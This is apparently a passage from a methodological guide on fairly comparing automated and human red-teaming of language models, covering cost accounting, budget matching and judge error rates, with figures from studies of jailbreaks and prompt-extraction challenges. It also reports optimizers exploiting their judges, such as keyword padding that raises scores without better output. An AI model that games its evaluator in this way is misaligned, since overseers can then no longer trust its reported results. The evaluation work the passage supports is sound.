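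Both the human attackers and the program need practice goals that are separate from the test goals. *HarmBench* sets aside 100 of its 510 goals for this purpose and forbids tuning on the other 410. The rule matters as much for the program's developers as for the attackers, because a developer who rewrites the program's instructions after seeing which test goals it missed gives it a second try that the human attackers didn't get.

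Pay affects how hard people try and which goals they pursue. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which participants earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses of $50 to $200 for higher scores. In red-teaming, an hourly wage alone gives people little reason to persist with a difficult goal, while a flat bonus per success draws them to easy ones. Assigning goals at random and paying more for harder ones reduces both problems. Organizers of an open platform have much less control over how attempts are distributed. On Crucible, a public site for attacking protected chatbots, a single challenge drew 55,201 of the 214,271 recorded attempts, and one user made 37,698.

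Finally, the tester should log every attempt, including abandoned ones. Collections of human attacks often include only the successes. Li and colleagues released 537 successful conversations containing 2,912 messages. Other testers can reuse these conversations but can't use them to calculate how often attempts failed. The conversations were also successful against particular defenses, so their success rate on a new target doesn't estimate how often the same people would succeed if they attacked that target themselves.

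Some teams don't have the resources to build a human baseline. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers who leave one out to explain why and to offer another point of comparison. For an attack program, that could be a published set of attacks plus a random baseline, as long as the report doesn't claim that the program beat human experts.

### Human expertise inside the automated arm

People also shape much of the automated arm by writing or selecting the seeds, writing the instructions for varying them, and listing strategies for the program to try. In Guo and colleagues' study, the automated attacker's prompt includes an explanation of how conflicting instructions should be resolved and an instruction to explore several strategies. A reader could easily credit the search with what such a prompt contributes, as with the expert hints in code evolution.

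Feffer and colleagues measured how much instructions can matter, using five sets that organizations such as Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had written for human red-teamers. A language model adapted each set to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. The same attack program, with nothing changed but the instructions, then used each version to write 100 prompts, refined them, and sent them to five targets.

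| Feature of the instructions | Success rate with it | Success rate without it |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 21.7% | 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | 15.1% | 18.7% |

Success rates also varied with the length of the instructions, at 18.0 percent for short ones, 14.9 percent for medium and 19.2 percent for long. The gain associated with examples was seven points, which would look respectable for a new search algorithm. But each of the five original sets either had examples or lacked them, so another difference between the sets could explain the gap. The search mattered too, since the program's prompts failed until it refined them.

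Comparing automated and manual attacks can therefore mean comparing two groups of experts, one of which may have spent months writing the program's materials while the other had half an hour per goal.

The remedy is to run the unmodified seeds as a separate baseline, with as many target queries as the search gets. With four seeds and 20 queries per fact, the museum would send each seed five times. Suppose it replaces its ordinary seeds with an experienced tester's questions. The guided search then exposes 68 wrong facts, ten more than the quiz writer's 58. If the seeds alone expose 65, the search added three of those ten, and the other seven came from the tester writing better questions than the quiz writer.

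Instructions and strategy lists can't attack a target by themselves, so they need a different check. The tester can rerun the program with a one-line instruction and no list, and see how far its success rate falls. The tester can also give the list to the people in the manual arm. If they then match the program's success rate, its advantage probably came from the list.

### Who wins

Published comparisons disagree about whether people or programs are better at attacking models. Li and colleagues found a large advantage for people, using 240 goals from HarmBench and defenses built on Llama 3 8B Instruct. One person had 30 minutes to achieve each goal. If that attempt succeeded only partly, a second person started from scratch, and a third did so if a reviewer rejected the result. For comparison, they ran six automated attacks with default settings.

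| Defense | People | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 51.7% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| LAT | 75.4% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| DERTA | 87.9% | 35.0% | 68.3% |

People and automated attacks worked under very different conditions. People could take unlimited turns and choose among three temperatures, while each automated attack had to succeed in a single turn. Two of the six automated attacks, unlike the people, had access to the model's internals. About 92 percent of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. If that share was the same for every defense, one-turn attacks by people succeeded on about 6 percent of the goals against LAT, close to the rate of the best automated attack. People restricted to one turn would have worked differently, so 6 percent is a minimum, but much of the human lead could come from the longer conversations.

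The choice of targets also favored human attackers. Researchers had promoted defenses like these because they resisted automated attacks, and nobody had selected them for resisting attacks made through conversation. Li and colleagues say that their results are not a one-to-one comparison, and that human testing costs orders of magnitude more than automated testing. Their study still shows that these defenses were vulnerable to human attackers even though automated attacks had low success rates.

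Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the opposite in 400 days of records from Crucible, which their company, Dreadnode, runs. The data cover 1,674 users and 30 challenges, most of which involve getting a chatbot to reveal a secret. Users solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they attempted with at least some automation, and 47.6 percent of those they attempted only by hand.

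However, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged 8.0. About 2 percent of all attempts on the site succeeded. If every attempt had that chance, a session of 8 attempts would include at least one success 15 percent of the time, and a session of 472 almost always would. The challenges varied widely in difficulty and users could return for more sessions, but such a large difference in the number of attempts could account for the entire lead.

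The automated and manual groups are harder to compare because they differ in number of requests partly by definition. The researchers first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier in which the number of requests was the strongest signal. Language models made the final judgments on likely cases. Users also chose their own methods, and those able to write an attack program were probably already more skilled.

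Combined approaches had a success rate of 63.1 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for pure automation. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend combining human creativity with automated testing. These success rates don't support the recommendation, but it may still be sound, since many users probably turned to automation only after failing by hand, which would leave the combined group with the harder cases.

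The difference between manual and automated attacks nearly disappears when each group is counted as a single attacker. In the paper's breakdown by challenge, people working only by hand solved 28 of the 30 challenges at least once, and people using automation solved 29. This comparison favors the manual group, which accounted for about 95 percent of all user-challenge pairs. It also doesn't show which method an individual tester should choose.

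The results of the two studies differ largely because they compared different things. Li and colleagues compared experienced attackers, who could hold long conversations, with programs limited to one turn. In the Crucible study, the human attackers were members of the public, 41 percent of whom never solved anything, and the automation could try hundreds of times. The goals also differed. A program can instantly recognize a leaked password and keep trying until it gets one, but deciding whether a long reply fulfills a harmful request takes judgment.

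Success rates also don't measure the discovery of new kinds of attack, which is one of the main reasons to employ people. Chouldechova and colleagues describe manual red-teaming as still critical for this. Once a person has found a new kind of attack, a program can repeat it against hundreds of goals, and those successes will count toward the automated arm's success rate.

More recent results concern how well automated testing can substitute for human testing. Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against their automated attacker. When people then attacked the model, it followed its higher-priority instructions 88.2 percent of the time, up from 63.8 percent before the training, so training against automated attacks also helped against human ones. In Li and colleagues' results, however, people succeeded more often against the defense CYGNET than against another defense, RR, even though CYGNET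 had resisted automated attacks better.

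## How to match budgets

On Crucible, automated sessions made far more attempts than manual ones. Giving both sides the same number of attempts would make the time they need unequal, because a script can send hundreds of messages in minutes, while a person would need days. Matching one resource usually leaves others unequal, so the tester has to decide which resource is scarce.

### Units

| Unit | The constraint it represents |
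|---|---|
| Target queries | rate limits, or the number of messages before someone notices and blocks the account |
| Judge calls | the price of verdicts, or the patience of human reviewers |
| Generator tokens | the bill for writing candidates, in a form that readers can reprice later |
| Computation | the hardware available, in floating-point operations or GPU hours |
| Money | everything that someone has to pay for |
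| Elapsed time | a release date |
| Human hours | the number of skilled people and how long they can stay |

Which budget to match depends on what the comparison is meant to find out. To learn whether an outsider could break a chatbot that suspends accounts after 50 suspicious messages, a tester should match target queries. A company choosing between two tools will usually want to match spending. Matching elapsed time favors unguided arms, because they can send 500 copies of a plain request at once, while a guided search has to wait for the scores from one batch before it writes the next.

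Two methods can run the same number of tests and still differ greatly in the time or money they use. EvoTox took longer than its random baseline to run the same number of tests. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example from code evolution, comparing its system with OpenEvolve, the simpler system it extends. OpenEvolve asks a language model for one program per call, and TurboEvolve asks for up to seven. Both stopped after evaluating 800 programs on mathematical problems and 100 on GPU tasks. On average, TurboEvolve made 73 percent fewer model calls and spent 71 percent less on API fees. On the circle-packing problem with Gemini 3 Flash, OpenEvolve scored slightly better (2.6352 against 2.6348) but spent $17.55, compared with $1.80 for TurboEvolve.

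Matching API fees instead makes other resources unequal. For just under $2 on the same problem, TurboEvolve evaluated about 797 programs and OpenEvolve 107. TurboEvolve also used 0.63 hours of evaluator time, compared with 0.18 for OpenEvolve, and about twice as much elapsed time. Which system is more efficient can depend on the unit. When the researchers ran a model on their own GPUs for one task, TurboEvolve used less than half as much active GPU time per program as OpenEvolve but about 20 percent more reserved GPU time, which is what a team pays for when it rents GPUs by the hour.

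Yang and colleagues repeated their main comparison six ways, matching input tokens, output tokens, cached input, API fees, evaluator time and elapsed time in turn. Of the 64 comparisons with enough data, TurboEvolve came first in 55 and second in nine. This is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on how the budget is measured, although a third of the possible comparisons lacked the data.

### The cost of an arm

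The total cost of an arm is

C = F + N(t + g + j)

where F is the fixed cost of preparing it, N is the number of candidates, and t, g and j are the costs per candidate of querying the target, running the generator and judging the reply. Any unit will do if all the terms share it. When one generator call writes seven candidates, g is a seventh of the price of the call.

Suppose a target query costs $0.002 and a verdict costs another $0.002. Resending the plain request requires no generator, so each attempt costs $0.004, and it succeeds with probability 0.6 percent. A guided search also pays $0.006 to write each candidate. That brings the cost to $0.010, and each candidate succeeds with probability 1.2 percent. If fixed costs are zero, the best-of-K formula gives these success rates:

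| Budget per goal | Resampling | Guided search |
|---|---|---|
| 200 target queries | 70% (200 attempts) | 91% (200 attempts) |
| $2 | 95% (500 attempts) | 91% (200 attempts) |

The search beats resampling when both get the same number of queries but loses when both get the same amount of money, because its candidates are twice as likely to succeed and cost two and a half times as much. When the probabilities are small, the two methods can be compared by p/c, the expected number of successes per dollar, where p is the probability that an attempt succeeds and c is its cost. This is 1.2 for the search and 1.5 for resampling. It doesn't depend on the size of the budget, so in this example resampling is ahead for any amount of money.

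A more expensive judge would change the result. If each verdict cost $0.004, a resample would cost $0.006 and a searched candidate $0.012, and the two arms would be practically tied. If the judge cost even more, as a person reading every reply would, the search would be more cost-effective because it needs fewer verdicts. Leaving the judge's cost out of the budget therefore favors whichever arm produces the most replies.

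The example assumes that every attempt in an arm has the same chance of success, independent of the others. Real arms won't behave this way, because goals differ in difficulty and a search that works should improve as it goes.

The tester also needs rules for what counts toward N and C. Yang and colleagues count the cost of every model call, including retries after a malformed reply. A program that crashes still counts as one of the 800 evaluations. A call that fails before producing a program adds to the cost but not to the number of programs. Every method gets the provider's discount for cached text. A run may slightly exceed its cap because nobody knows the price of the last call until it ends. All of these rules also apply to attack generators, whose language models sometimes refuse to write an attack. Leaving refusals out of the record understates the cost of the search. Since prices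 change, a report should give the numbers of calls and tokens as well as the bill.

### Fixed costs and reuse

The fixed cost F covers whatever the tester spends before sending the first test candidate, such as training an attack model, tuning its settings and writing seeds. It should also include failed attempts. If a developer trained ten attack models and kept the best, developing the attack took ten training runs, even if the paper describes only one. Someone who downloads the finished attack doesn't have to repeat those runs, so it is useful to know both the cost of discovering the attack and the cost of using it. Tuning the baseline should be counted too, because a search that its developers tuned for a month has an advantage over a baseline they set up in an afternoon, even if both have the same budget during the test.

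An attack with a high fixed cost can still be the cheapest if it works on many goals. An attempt that succeeds with probability p takes 1/p tries on average, so achieving one goal costs c/p. Let the reusable attack cost cᵣ per try and succeed with probability pᵣ, and let per-goal sampling cost cₛ and succeed with probability pₛ. Over G goals, the reusable attack is cheaper when

F + G·cᵣ/pᵣ < G·cₛ/pₛ

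which means when

G > F / (cₛ/pₛ − cᵣ/pᵣ)

Plain resampling, at $0.004 per try and a 0.6 percent success rate, costs about $0.67 per achieved goal. Suppose another attack costs $300 to develop and then succeeds on 20 percent of tries at $0.004 each, or $0.02 per achieved goal. The developed attack becomes cheaper than resampling at 464 goals. For the museum's 100 facts, it would cost $302, against $67 for resampling. If the $300 covered only the last of ten equally expensive development runs, the break-even point would be about 4,640 goals.

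Goals on other targets count toward G if the attack works there too. But an attack that a developer blocks after 200 goals never recovers its $300. The formula also assumes that both arms keep trying until they succeed, so it doesn't apply to goals that the plain request can never achieve.

Sharing work across goals made a large difference in one study. *Comparative Analysis of Automated Red Teaming in LLMs* (Martignago, Pagliuso Neto and Miers) tested three attack methods on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 18 goals from HarmBench. Each method got 500 iterations per goal, which the researchers describe as an equal budget, but the amount of work in an iteration differs by method. GPTFuzzer rewrites one attack template and tries it on all 18 goals. PAPILLON writes a template for a single goal and stops working on that goal after a success. AttnGCG, which needs access to the target model's internals,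 makes one small change to a string of text.

| Method | Goals achieved, of 18 | Target queries | API fees | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 15 | 9,000 | $0.47 | 3 h 9 min |
| PAPILLON | 4 | 6,600 | $2.70 | 5 h 47 min |
| AttnGCG | 1 | not reported | none | 6 h 26 min |

GPTFuzzer spreads the price of each template over 18 goals, so its generator cost per candidate, g, is one eighteenth of that price. With 180 goals, GPTFuzzer's fees would stay near $0.47, while PAPILLON's would rise to about $27 if it behaved the same way on the new goals. PAPILLON also incurs fees for using a language model to judge replies, whereas GPTFuzzer uses a small local classifier.

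The fees exclude the cost of the GPU that ran the target. At an assumed $2 per hour for the GPU, the totals are about $6.76 for GPTFuzzer, $14.27 for PAPILLON and $12.86 for AttnGCG. PAPILLON then costs about twice as much as GPTFuzzer, compared with almost six times as much on fees alone. AttnGCG has no fees, so its total is all GPU cost.

The $0.47 also leaves out human work. GPTFuzzer started from 25 human-written attack templates, while PAPILLON started from none. Martignago and colleagues think these templates may already have worked on this target without much rewriting. A baseline that sent each template unchanged 20 times per goal could have tested this with the same 500 queries and no generator.

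The researchers call their margins indicative rather than statistically robust, which is fair given 18 goals and a judge that nobody checked by hand. They add that one more success or failure could change the ranking, but this seems too cautious when 11 goals separate the top two methods. A stronger objection is that the final judge could consider many of GPTFuzzer's successes on each goal but only one reply from each of the other methods.

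### Plotting success against budget

A comparison at one budget can mislead even when the tester has counted every cost. Suppose that resampling still succeeds 0.6 percent of the time on average, but now has a 1 percent chance on 60 percent of the goals and no chance on the rest. The search still has a 1.2 percent chance on every goal, and the prices stay at $0.004 and $0.010.

| Budget per goal | Resampling | Guided search |
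|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 13% | 11% |
| $0.20 | 24% | 21% |
| $0.40 | 38% | 38% |
| $1.00 | 55% | 70% |
| $2.00 | 60% | 91% |

A tester who compared the methods only at $0.20 would choose resampling, even though the search leads by more than 30 points at $2. The curves cross at about $0.40, when resampling has already achieved many of the goals it can.

To draw such a curve, the tester logs the running cost of every candidate and records the total spent on each goal by the first success. The height of the curve at budget b is the share of goals achieved for b or less. One run up to the highest budget gives the whole curve, unless the search method depends on the budget. For example, a search that explores broadly for the first half of its budget needs a separate run for each budget. Adding the fixed cost, divided by the number of goals, shifts the whole curve to the right.

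Software-testing theory describes when such curves cross. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* (Böhme and Paul, 2014) divides a program's possible inputs into groups in which either every input reveals an error or none does. Its ideal systematic tester tries only one input per group, but choosing that input takes analysis, so each test uses c units of the budget. A random tester uses one unit per test but may hit the same group many times.

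With 100 groups of equal size and c = 2, random testing covers 55 percent of the inputs after 80 units, while systematic testing covers 40 percent. Both reach 80 percent after 160 units. After that, systematic testing is ahead because most random tests land in groups that are already covered.

How much analysis is worth paying for therefore depends on how thorough the tester wants to be. To cover a share x of the inputs, a systematic test must cost less than

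1 / (e·x·(1 − x))

times as much as a random one, where e is about 2.718. Otherwise random testing gets there sooner on average. For 90 percent coverage the limit is 4.1, so if a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic one must take less than 41. For 99 percent coverage the limit is about 37. These limits apply to the programs that suit systematic testing best. When all groups are the same size, the break-even cost at 90 percent coverage is only about 2.6.

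This result applies better to a search for many different failures, such as one that fills an archive, than to a search for a single failure. Böhme and Paul exclude techniques that look for just one failing input, and they assume that an input always gives the same result, which isn't true of chatbots. Their systematic tester never wastes a test, whereas a real attack search often repeats itself and so justifies less extra effort per test. But a real search may also learn from its scores where failures are likely, which their tester cannot do.

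### Dividing a budget between searching and sampling

Searching and resampling can also share a budget. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ask how an attacker should divide computation between improving a prompt and drawing more replies to it. With a constant price per reply, their constraint is

Σₜ (oₜ + nₜ·s) ≤ B

where oₜ is the cost of improvement step t, nₜ is the number of replies drawn at that step, s is the cost of a reply and B is the budget. They count floating-point operations, so the results do not depend on the hardware.

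The researchers tested five existing attacks on four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using 100 goals from HarmBench. One step of improving the prompt took as much computation as sampling 35 to 392 replies, depending on the attack. In their standard form, the attacks sampled only one reply for evaluation, after the last improvement step. Moving computation from improving prompts to sampling replies raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points for the same total computation, or matched the original results with as little as a hundredth of it. Later prompts were consistently better than the first only in GCG, with a weaker trend in PAIR.

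One of their results seems to show that plain sampling cannot compete. On Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 copies of the plain request succeeded on 65 percent of goals, while a modified GCG needed only 50 replies per goal to reach 84 percent. But GCG also spent computation on improving the prompt. The paper puts one step of GCG at about 92 replies, which gives these rough totals if the modified version costs the same:

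| Arm | Replies judged per goal | Computation per goal, in replies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 50 | 50 | 46% |
| 5 improvement steps | 50 | 510 | 64% |
| Plain request | 1,000 | 1,000 | 65% |
| 250 improvement steps | 50 | 23,050 | 84% |

Measured this way, reaching 84 percent took about 23 times as much computation as reaching 65 percent. Fitting the earlier power-law forecast to the two plain-request results gives about 78 percent at 23,000 replies, but that extends the forecast well beyond a factor of ten. The five-step arm is better evidence for the search, since it nearly equaled 1,000 plain requests with about half the computation. It also needed only 50 verdicts. The constraint has no term for judging, and adding one would favor the improved prompts.

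In the same experiments, which version of GCG did better depended on the number of replies. After 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, standard GCG succeeded on 37 percent of goals with one reply and the modified version on 29 percent. With 50 replies, the modified version led by 84 percent to 79. The ranking of targets also changed with the number of replies. Standard GCG succeeded less often on Gemma 3 1B than on Llama 3.1 8B with one reply (20 percent against 37), but more often with 50 (87 against 79). The experiments used 100 goals, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

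The amount of computation a method uses does not reliably indicate how long it takes to run. AttnGCG, the slowest method in the Brazilian study, extends GCG. If its steps take about as much computation as GCG's, 500 of them take as much as generating 46,000 replies. GPTFuzzer used 500 replies per goal, but AttnGCG's run took only about twice as long as GPTFuzzer's. Beyer and colleagues note that sampling saves time in proportion to computation only if the program generates many replies in parallel.

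### Caps and actual spending

Many studies cap each search and treat the cap as a matched budget. In *An Evolutionary Black-Box Framework for Adversarial Prompt Generation in Large Language Models*, Sun and Karafili test two evolutionary methods on 574 goals and stop every search after eight generations. They say this gives a "controlled and comparable query budget" across experiments. They count any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

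One method had a population of 10 and the other a population of 14, which over eight generations allows 80 and 112 target queries per goal. On Llama 2 7B with its default system prompt, the smaller population succeeded on 23.5 percent of goals and the larger on 30.3 percent. If every goal were equally hard and the smaller population had kept its success rate per query for another 32 queries, it would have reached about 31 percent, so the higher cap alone could explain the difference. However, both methods also add new candidates during the run, and their processor times differed by only 9 percent, so the real gap in queries may have been smaller. A log of each method's queries would show the actual gap.

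The baseline in this study was the plain request, apparently sent once per goal. It succeeded on 0.9 percent of the goals, or about five. Depending on how evenly the chance of success was spread over the goals, 80 repeats could have succeeded on anywhere from 0.9 to 51 percent of them. The upper figure is more than twice the rate of the method with 80 queries. Testing the plain request with 80 and 112 attempts per goal would have shown whether repetition alone does as well.

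Sun and Karafili also compare running times with AutoDAN, which uses the target's internal probabilities. On Llama 2, the stronger version of AutoDAN succeeded on 61.3 percent of goals in about 60 hours, close to the 59 and 65 hours of the two evolutionary methods. Sun and Karafili call these times indicative because the programs divide their work differently. The results also call for caution because the same durations are labelled as processor time in one table and elapsed time in another. Sun and Karafili say that they used a different set of goals for the comparison with AutoDAN, yet they report exactly the same success rates and times for their own methods as before.

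An arm that stops at its first success will also spend less than its cap. With a cap of $2 per goal, the search in the earlier example would spend $0.76 on average and resampling $0.63. In the Brazilian study, PAPILLON made 6,600 of a possible 9,000 queries, partly because of its early successes. A report should give both the cap, which limits the goals an arm can achieve, and the average spending, which determines the total cost.

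### Pricing human hours

Comparing the cost of people and programs requires an hourly price for human work. That price includes wages, employers' costs, recruitment and bonuses, while training and practice belong in F. For volunteers, a reasonable price is what it would cost to hire someone equally skilled, because a tester repeating the study may not find volunteers.

The automated method also requires paid human work. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours setting up the museum's program, which then costs $20 to run on all 100 facts and exposes 60 wrong ones. A quiz writer working live exposes 38 wrong facts after 10 hours, 57 after 20, 60 after 24 and 66 after 40 (these numbers are also invented). The table shows how many wrong facts the writer would expose if the museum spent the program's total cost on the writer instead.

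| Engineer, per hour | Writer, per hour | Cost of the program | Writer's hours for that money | Wrong facts the writer exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | $1,220 | 20 | 57 |
| $90 | $45 | $1,820 | 40 | 66 |
| $45 | $90 | $920 | 10 | 38 |

The program is slightly ahead when both people earn the same, and the writer is ahead when the engineer earns twice as much. Doubling both wages would barely change the result, because labor is nearly the whole cost of both arms. If the museum left the setup time out of the budget, the program's $20 would pay for only 20 minutes of the writer's time at $60 an hour, and the writer would appear to do very badly. If the museum could use the same setup for ten chatbots, the budget for each would include two hours of the engineer's time plus the $20, or $140 in all, which would pay for little more than two hours of writing.

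Because any hourly rate is partly a guess, the tester should work out the rate at which the ranking changes. The writer needs 24 hours to match the program's 60 wrong facts. With the engineer at $60 an hour, the program costs $1,220, so the break-even rate for the writer is about $51 an hour. For a single chatbot, the writer is cheaper only below that rate. If writers with the right skills cost between $70 and $100 an hour, the program is cheaper at any reasonable rate. If they cost between $40 and $80, the ranking depends on whom the museum hires, and the report should give the break-even rate instead of naming a winner.

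## How to score both sides alike

Cost per success depends on what the judge counts as a success. Two arms with the same goals, budget and judge can still get misleading success rates, because the judge may make more mistakes on one arm's replies than on the other's.

### What a judge's errors do to a success rate

Let α be the true success rate, the share of replies that really are failures under the tester's definition. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags. Its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of other replies that it flags by mistake. With one attempt per goal, a share α of the replies are real failures, of which the judge flags a share TPR. The remaining 1 − α are not failures, but the judge flags a share FPR of them anyway. The expected measured rate is therefore

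TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to two systems that both have a true rate of 50 percent. The judge is right about 80 percent of the replies from each system, yet it measures a rate of 46 percent for the first and 60 percent for the second. These figures imply a TPR of 76 percent and an FPR of 16 percent on the first system, and 90 and 30 percent on the second. The judge flags replies from the second system more readily, so it catches more real failures but also produces more false alarms. The two effects cancel out in its accuracy, but both increase the measured rate.

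The same can happen with two attack methods on one system. An attack that adds nonsense characters may make the target ramble, and judges sometimes mistake rambling for compliance. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that flagged replies containing only a placeholder for an unknown word. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on groups of AI agents, checked its model judge against human labels on 140 logs. The judge's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 100 percent for two kinds of attack and 75 percent for another.

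Lenient judges distorted early research on jailbreaks. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce an attack with a published success rate of 43 percent on GPT-4 and got mostly vacuous or incoherent replies. They then had five people rate each of 1,361 replies to 17 jailbreak methods from 1 to 5, rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, and compared the medians with the scores of automated judges. A judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases scored replies 0.48 too high on average, and its ranking of the methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking. The researchers' explanation is that jailbreaks which get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse, so a judge that checks only for refusals gives full credit for useless answers.

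Newer judges still disagree. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges on the same 1,040 replies from two Llama models attacked with GCG. The success rate was 4.2 percent on Llama 2 and 5.0 percent on Llama 3 according to one researcher's labels, a difference well within chance. It was 4.4 and 1.9 percent according to the HarmBench classifier, but 3.5 and 7.7 percent according to OpenAI's moderation tool, so a paper's conclusion about which model was safer could depend on its choice of judge. Some of the disagreement was error, since the moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 replies that the researcher had not counted as successes, and 32 of them contained stock refusal phrases.

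A large lead held up better across judges. All eight ranked a method that edits the model's internals above GCG, though the gap ranged from 58 to 91 points.

The judges also differ in what they check: some check whether the model did what it was told, and others whether the reply could do harm. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. Before the run, a tester should write the definition and, if the judge gives grades, choose the cutoff. One judge in the study scored replies from 1 to 5. The success rate was 4.6 percent when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3 percent when only 5s did.

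### How false positives accumulate

A small FPR barely changes a one-shot rate but can account for most of a best-of-K rate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of replies and the target never fails. After 200 attempts at a goal, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, so the target appears to fail on 87 percent of goals. An arm with more attempts therefore also records more false successes.

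Giving both arms 200 attempts removes that advantage, but the false alarms can still hide a real difference:

| True chance of success per attempt | True best-of-200 rate | Measured rate, with a 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87% |
| 0.2% | 33% | 91% |
| 0.4% | 55% | 94% |

If the baseline succeeds on 0.2 percent of attempts and the search on 0.4 percent, the search's true lead of 22 points shrinks to three. The table assumes that the judge catches every real failure and that its mistakes are independent. If its mistakes are instead concentrated on a few goals, they affect fewer goals overall.

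Few judges have an FPR as low as 1 percent on replies to attacks. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six judges on two sets of human-labeled replies. The best had an FPR of 5.8 percent on the set that included refusals. At that rate, a target that never fails would appear to fail on 45 percent of goals after ten attempts. The figure would probably be lower for a target that keeps giving the same plain refusal, since a judge is less likely to misclassify it.

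Mu's results also show why accuracy is a poor guide to a judge's quality. The other set had 330 replies, of which 73 were real successes, so a judge that never flagged anything would have been right 78 percent of the time. One judge classified 85.5 percent of the replies correctly, but more than a third of those it flagged were not successes.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) looked for this problem in actual attacks. Its researchers ran five methods on four open models, used an automated judge to pick out apparent successes, and had people label 6,642 of them. By the paper's counts, which contradict its percentages, people considered only 1,437 of these replies harmful, or 22 percent. These counts fit the paper's remark that the most harmless label was also the most common.

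Best-of-N, which makes random surface changes and serves as a baseline elsewhere, gained most from the judge's mistakes. On one small model, it had the highest measured success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged replies that were really harmful. Judge errors can therefore inflate the measured success rates of random methods as well as search methods. The correction is rough because it treats each goal as having one flagged reply. A goal with several flagged replies is more likely to include a real success, so the researchers recommend collecting more than one flagged reply per goal.

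These replies were picked out by a version of Souly and colleagues' judge, which had shown almost no bias in their tests. Such a judge can still flag many replies wrongly when real failures are rare. If 0.25 percent of replies are real failures and the judge wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, only a fifth of the flagged replies are real failures, even though the judge is right about 99 percent of all replies. Best-of-N made up to 10,000 attempts per goal, and most were unsuccessful.

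The paper's main finding, that judges do little better than chance, needs a similar qualification. The test used only replies that one judge had already counted as successful attacks, rightly or wrongly, so it left out the refusals that are easy to classify. Judges would do much better on all the replies from a run.

### When the search finds the judge's mistakes

So far we have assumed that the false positive rate (FPR) stays constant during a run. A guided search can raise it, because the search keeps whatever scores well, including attacks wrongly scored as successes.

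Suppose the museum judges replies by searching for "1874", the rule that wrongly marks "three years after 1871" as a failure. Questions that mention an earlier event sometimes get such a reply. The random arm occasionally produces such questions, and 1 percent of its replies are false alarms. A search that reuses successful questions on the next fact will produce more of them, until perhaps 5 percent of its replies are false alarms. On 100 facts that the chatbot always gets right, with 20 questions per fact, the random arm would appear to expose 18 errors and the search 64.

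*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, reports that the Rainbow Teaming search ended up exploiting the model that scored its prompts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that rewrote an agent's instructions. The judge favored certain keywords, so the program had the agent wrap every explanation in boilerplate full of them, which raised the score without improving the explanations.

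*A Coin Flip for Safety* includes an attack of this type, a version of GCG that uses a judge's score to guide its search. When this attack was run on Llama 3.1 8B, a different judge scored a harmful reply above a harmless one only 48 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. For ordinary GCG, the figure was 64 percent. This suggests that searching against a judge produces replies that are hard to judge. But across the attacks, neither the judges' scores nor the human ratings rose consistently during the search, so the study doesn't show that a search gets steadily better at fooling its judge.

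### A second judge for the final score

The easiest remedy is to guide the search with one judge and compute the final success rate with another, because the search can't adapt to verdicts it never receives. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this when training models that handle images and text, using a large judge model only for the final evaluation.

How much this helps depends on which replies the second judge grades. Suppose each judge has an FPR of 1 percent, the target never fails, and the search makes 200 attempts per goal. If the second judge grades all 200 replies, 87 percent of goals still appear achieved. If it grades only one reply that the first judge flagged, and the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, the figure falls to 0.87 × 0.01, or just under 1 percent. If the judges make identical mistakes, the figure stays at 87 percent.

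The second judge should therefore be one that is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. Chouldechova and colleagues reran a method that used a scoring model to select one of many replies for the judge. The result was only modestly lower than when the judge itself selected the reply. The original researchers had trained the scoring model and the judge in the same way on similar data, so the two probably shared many mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that averaging several judges didn't solve the problem either, because on some goals the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong.

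Testing with a different judge can also show that an improvement is real. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) trained a model to resist attacks using verdicts from one family of judges and tested it with a judge from another. The model still improved on eight of 11 measures. If it had only learned to score well with the first judge, most of these gains should have disappeared.

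Both arms need the same procedure. If the first judge chooses which of the search's replies to submit, it should do the same for the random arm, even though that arm never uses the judge's verdicts to write candidates. Otherwise the search gets 200 chances to find a good reply, compared with one for the random arm.

### Human checks from each arm

Two automated judges can share a mistake that a person would spot, so people should check some of the verdicts. The tester should draw a random sample of replies from each arm, mix the samples and hide which arm each reply came from, because a person who knows that a reply came from an elaborate attack may expect it to be harmful.

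With the judge's error rates in hand, the tester can estimate the true success rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this by solving the earlier formula for α:

α ≈ (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

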